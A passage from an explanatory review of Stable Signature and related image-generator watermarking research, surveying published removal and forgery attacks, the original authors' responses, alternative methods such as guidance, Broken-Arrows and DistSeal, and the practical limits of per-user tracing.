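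The defence's test was also easy, because Shaan and colleagues tried it only against the kind of attack it had trained on, and not against purification or the Duke attack. They call the gains "minor improvements". One difficulty they identify is that the attacker can aim for any other signature, while the defender has to preserve a single one.

*Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (Lei, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that puts the mark in the starting noise and trains the decoder to produce a normal picture only when the noise carries that mark. A user who substitutes ordinary noise gets a ruined image. Tree-Ring lacks this protection, which makes it unsuitable for open models. But the protection is in the decoder's weights, so its strength again depends on how well those weights resist retraining.

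Some newer work still relies on the kind of test that misled readers in 2023. *FedOT* (2026), a watermarking scheme for generators that several parties train together, reports that retraining on clean images raised the FID from below 22 to above 26, and concludes that removal "inevitably impacts the quality of generated images". One unsuccessful attack cannot show that this is inevitable, and a rise of about four points might not deter an attacker.

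A mark moved out of the decoder can be weakened by ordinary fine-tuning. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) put a 64-bit mark into the part of the generator that produces the latent, where replacing the decoder does not remove it. They then imitated a user who customises the model with no intention of removing the mark, using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Training on 50 unmarked images reduced bit accuracy to 82% in one model and 76% in another, and more aggressive training reduced it to 70% and 65%. A mark in the decoder survives this kind of customisation, but Rebuffi and colleagues list it as "vulnerable to decoder replacement".

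## How the authors and other researchers responded

None of Stable Signature's authors appears to have published a rebuttal of the Duke paper. The closest thing to a reply is a footnote in Fernandez's doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), which reprints the 2023 paper as a chapter with a few revisions. Fernandez keeps the claim that retraining the decoder can hardly reduce bit accuracy without spoiling the images, but adds in the footnote that Hu and colleagues later removed the mark with "a more sophisticated fine-tuning process" and little loss of quality. He does not dispute their figures or set-up.

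### What else changed in the thesis

Some of the thesis's other edits are small. In 2023, Fernandez and colleagues wrote that post-hoc marking gave worse-looking images than Stable Signature. The thesis limits this claim to "our post-hoc watermarking", meaning the versions they had built themselves. It still calls access to the generator's original autoencoder a strong assumption and describes the marks as robust.

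The chapter's conclusion changed more. Fernandez now calls the method's "intrusive nature" its biggest drawback. A company has to recheck image quality for every generator it alters and maintain many altered models, whereas a post-hoc scheme needs one encoder. He also thinks a mark built into each generator is hard to standardise across an industry. He suggests that a post-hoc mark may better suit companies that do not plan to release their model, or that want to use it for many purposes.

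This leaves openly released models as the main use for Stable Signature, but an attacker can retrain those models' decoders. Fernandez does not discuss that difficulty in the thesis. In the last chapter, he still recommends building watermarks into the weights of open models, and asks whether the uploader or the hosting site should be responsible for the watermarks.

The same chapter says that an attack on a watermark "always damages the quality" of the content, which is hard to reconcile with the footnote unless "damage" includes changes that nobody would notice. Fernandez accepts that training cannot prepare a watermark for every attack, giving regeneration with a diffusion model as an example. He sees more promise in watermarks that affect the picture's content, as Tree-Ring's does, but notes that nobody had yet built one into a model's weights.

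His standard for success is also modest. A watermark should dissuade "99% of the population" by making removal deliberate and complicated enough. Stable Signature may not meet this standard when the model is open. Few people will ever retrain a decoder, but one person can do so and upload the result, and everyone else only has to download it.

### Why the mark sits in the fine detail

Since 2023, Furon has contributed a diagnosis of Stable Signature and an alternative method. In *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*, Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (2025), including Furon, generated images from the same prompts with and without Stable Signature and compared their frequency spectra. The energy that Stable Signature added was concentrated in a band of high frequencies, which describe edges and texture rather than broad areas of light and colour.

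The team attributes this to the decoder's job of enlarging the latent and filling in fine detail. They think the mark has "relatively low robustness" to JPEG compression because JPEG discards much of the high-frequency content.

The explanation fits the 2023 results, where JPEG compression at quality 50 lowered bit accuracy more than any other edit in the main robustness test. It also fits the watermark's poor performance against blur in WAVES, though the extractor's training also affects that result.

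### Steering the generator towards the signature

Gesny and colleagues keep the Stable Signature extractor but leave the decoder unchanged. Their method, called guidance, works while the generator is removing noise from the latent. At each step, the program produces a provisional version of the finished picture and runs the extractor on it. It then calculates which small change to the latent would bring the extractor's reading closer to the signature, and uses the result to adjust the generator's next step. To help the mark survive editing, the program also makes compressed, cropped and brightened versions of the provisional picture and combines the corrections calculated from each.

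The calculation uses the extractor's 48 raw outputs, before rounding to bits. If u is the signature written as a list of +1s and −1s, and φ(x) is the list of raw outputs for picture x, guidance tries to reduce

L = 1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between φ(x) and u. The detector uses the same angle. If the outputs for unmarked images are equally likely to point in any direction, the chance that one of them falls within an angle θ of the signature is

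p = ½ [1 − I(cos²θ; ½, (M − 1)/2)]

for angles below 90 degrees, where M is 48 and I is the regularised incomplete beta function. (The paper prints a plus sign for this case, which would give the closest matches the highest false positive rates.) A false positive rate of one in ten billion requires an angle of about 40 degrees or less.

The formula is valid only if the extractor's outputs are whitened. When Gesny and colleagues chose signatures to match the biases of uncorrected extractors, the detectors flagged about 1% of unmarked images instead of the one in a million the formula predicted. After whitening, the formula agreed with the counts on two collections of a million images each. Guidance therefore keeps the original method's control over false alarms, although the team could check this only down to a rate of about one in a million.

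The team then compared guidance with the original retrained decoder, using the same extractor for both. The table gives the true positive rate at a false positive rate of one in ten billion, averaged over untouched images and five edits: two levels of JPEG compression, a crop to half, a brightness change and doubled contrast. The last column compares the guided images with their unmarked versions.

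| Generator | Retrained decoder | Guidance | PSNR of guided images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 19.6 |
| Flux | 0.53 | 0.99 | 25.4 |
| Sana | 0.57 | 0.98 | 28.6 |

This is a large improvement, but the false positive rate is very strict. The original bit-counting test would require 45 of the 48 bits to match at that rate. Guidance also changes the picture more than the retrained decoder does, since the original method's PSNR was about 30. Gesny and colleagues consider PSNR the wrong measure here and describe the differences as mostly slight shifts in tone, colour or shape. The FID was no worse than for unmarked images. This seems a fair defence of the image quality, but a method that is allowed to change the picture more also has more room for a mark, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from spreading the mark across more frequencies.

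Guidance also addresses the attack that uses the generator's original autoencoder, a weakness that Fernandez and colleagues had conceded in 2023. It calculates its corrections through the original decoder, so it favours changes that the decoder preserves. The guidance team found that the mark survived this attack.

Guidance slows generation. In a test with Sana and a different extractor, full guidance took 325 steps, compared with 25 for ordinary generation. Guiding only the last 15 steps reduced the total to 130. Pictures with little texture, such as those with flat skies, also remain hard to mark.

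Guidance does not help once users hold the weights. It leaves the weights unchanged, so a user can run the ordinary generation code and get unmarked images. To include guidance in a public release, a provider would also have to publish the extractor, which the 2023 paper advised keeping private. The team describes guidance as complementary to altered decoders, and a provider could use both, but if a user skipped the guidance, the images would carry only the decoder's mark.

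### Detectors without a secret key

Relying on a private extractor also conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle, the usual rule in security engineering that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Gesny and Giboulot (2026) argue in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* that modern neural detectors lack a secret key. Anyone who obtains the network can therefore use it to erase marks or copy them onto other images. Fernandez makes much the same point in his thesis. He mentions cryptographic methods that would let outsiders detect a mark without learning how to remove it, but says they require too much computation for wide use.

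Gesny and Giboulot, who work at the same Inria centre in Rennes as Furon, compared two neural post-hoc marks, TrustMark and VideoSeal, with Broken-Arrows, a scheme that Furon and Patrick Bas published in 2008. Fernandez and others at Meta had developed VideoSeal after Stable Signature. Broken-Arrows describes an image by its wavelet coefficients, which record detail at different scales and positions. A secret key determines 128 directions in which to measure those coefficients, and 50 cone-shaped regions in the resulting space. The embedder moves the image deep inside the nearest cone.

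The test used 200 photographs, a false positive rate of one in a million, and marks of equal strength, with a PSNR of 42 decibels. In the white-box test, the attacker knew everything about the detector. Erasing the neural marks kept the PSNR near 60, close to the smallest differences an ordinary image file can record. Erasing Broken-Arrows from every image lowered it to about 40, even though Gesny and Giboulot had also given the attacker its key. That gap of 20 decibels means a hundred times as much squared error. In the black-box test, where the attacker could only get yes-or-no answers from the detector, up to 2,000 times per image, the gap was still nearly 15 decibels.

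VideoSeal did better in some of the other tests. When attackers had no access to the detector and used a substitute score to guide their changes, Broken-Arrows was the most secure as long as they kept the PSNR above 35, while VideoSeal held up better if they accepted more damage. VideoSeal was also marginally ahead against attacks that used no feedback, though these erased any of the three marks only at a PSNR of 30 or less. Regeneration with a diffusion model worked equally well against all three, so a secret key offers no obvious protection against the type of attack that most harmed Stable Signature in WAVES. The study also left out crops and rotations, which neural methods usually handle well.

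Gesny and Giboulot did not test Stable Signature, but their white-box result probably applies to it, at least qualitatively. Its extractor belongs to the same family of neural detectors as those they tested, and Fernandez and colleagues had already used the extractor to remove the watermark.

### A decoder for every user

Varlamov, Diatlova and Spirin (2024) point out in *METR* that tracing individual users with Stable Signature requires a separately trained decoder for each message. They conclude that the method "is not feasible" for a service with millions of users.

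The computing time alone does not support this claim. At one GPU-minute per decoder, a million users would require roughly 694 GPU-days, or about a week on a hundred GPUs. Fernandez and colleagues estimated that their experiments had used about 2,000 GPU-days, nearly three times as much. Storing a million decoders and loading the right one for each request would probably be a bigger problem for a hosted service.

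The signature's length is a more serious limit. If the detector compares every image with a million signatures and the overall false positive rate must stay below one in a million, each comparison can produce a false match only once in a trillion. By the binomial formula, that requires 47 matching bits out of 48. An untouched image averages 47.5 matching bits, but one compressed at JPEG quality 50 averages about 42, so most images compressed that much would go untraced.

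Varlamov and colleagues propose METR++, which combines two watermarks. Stable Signature identifies a group of users, and a ring pattern in the starting noise, adapted from Tree-Ring, identifies the user within that group. If the rings carried ten bits, each group could hold 1,024 users, and a million users would need only 977 decoders, which would take about 16 GPU-hours to train. However, Varlamov and colleagues acknowledge that users of an openly released model could leave out marks like the rings. Only the group signature would then remain.

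WOUAF, which Rebuffi and colleagues describe as an extension of Stable Signature, reduces training in a different way. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that sets the weights of another network. According to *CSGuard* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a single training pass is enough to produce user-specific marks, which avoids a separate training run for each user. But the mark is still in the decoder, which an attacker can retrain or replace.

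### What companies use, and what might replace it

Companies have mostly chosen post-hoc marking, which adds the watermark after the image is generated, as Fernandez's thesis suggests. Rebuffi and colleagues, a group at Meta that includes Fernandez, call it "the method of choice for industry deployment" because it is flexible and works with any generator. Gesny and Giboulot say that in-generation methods are hard to fit into existing systems, and they cite Google's SynthID among the post-hoc alternatives. They see no disadvantage in post-hoc marking when the generator runs only on a company's servers.

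The starting-noise marks that withstand regeneration better cannot easily replace Stable Signature. Users of an open model can usually skip them, as Gesny and Giboulot also point out in *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026). The marks are also easy to forge. An attacker can take one marked picture, use any diffusion model to estimate its starting noise, and generate a different picture from that noise, which the detector attributes to the original user. In tests by Lai and colleagues, this attack succeeded every time against existing schemes. Their defence, which ties generation and detection to a secret matrix, reduced the success rate to 28%.

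Some researchers have therefore kept the watermark in the model's weights but tried moving it from the decoder to the network that produces the latent. AquaLoRA (2024) does this with LoRA fine-tuning. Rebuffi and colleagues criticise AquaLoRA because its pattern doesn't depend on the image, so it cannot place the mark where a given image would hide it.

Their own design, DistSeal, starts with an embedder that adds a message to the latent and an extractor that reads the message from the finished picture. They then fine-tune the generator on latents that all carry one fixed message, until it produces marked latents by itself. To test whether adapting the pattern to the picture helps, they trained a second embedder that ignored the picture. Its average bit accuracy over a range of edits was 91.8%, compared with 95.2% for the adaptive embedder. After combined edits, the figures were 73.9% and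 84.3%. This supports the criticism of AquaLoRA only indirectly, because both embedders were their own and they ran the comparison before building the mark into the generator.

An ordinary post-hoc mark trained the same way scored 97.8% on average and 97.3% after combined edits, so marking the latent made the message less robust. Rebuffi and colleagues accept the lower robustness because marking the latent is up to 20 times faster and because they found latent marks easier to build into a generator than pixel marks.

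DistSeal also needs much more training for each signature. Building one message into the diffusion model took 100,000 training steps, compared with 100 for a Stable Signature decoder, and a different message would need its own run. That may be acceptable for a provider that only wants to recognise its model's images, but it would be much harder to justify for one that wants to give every customer a different signature.
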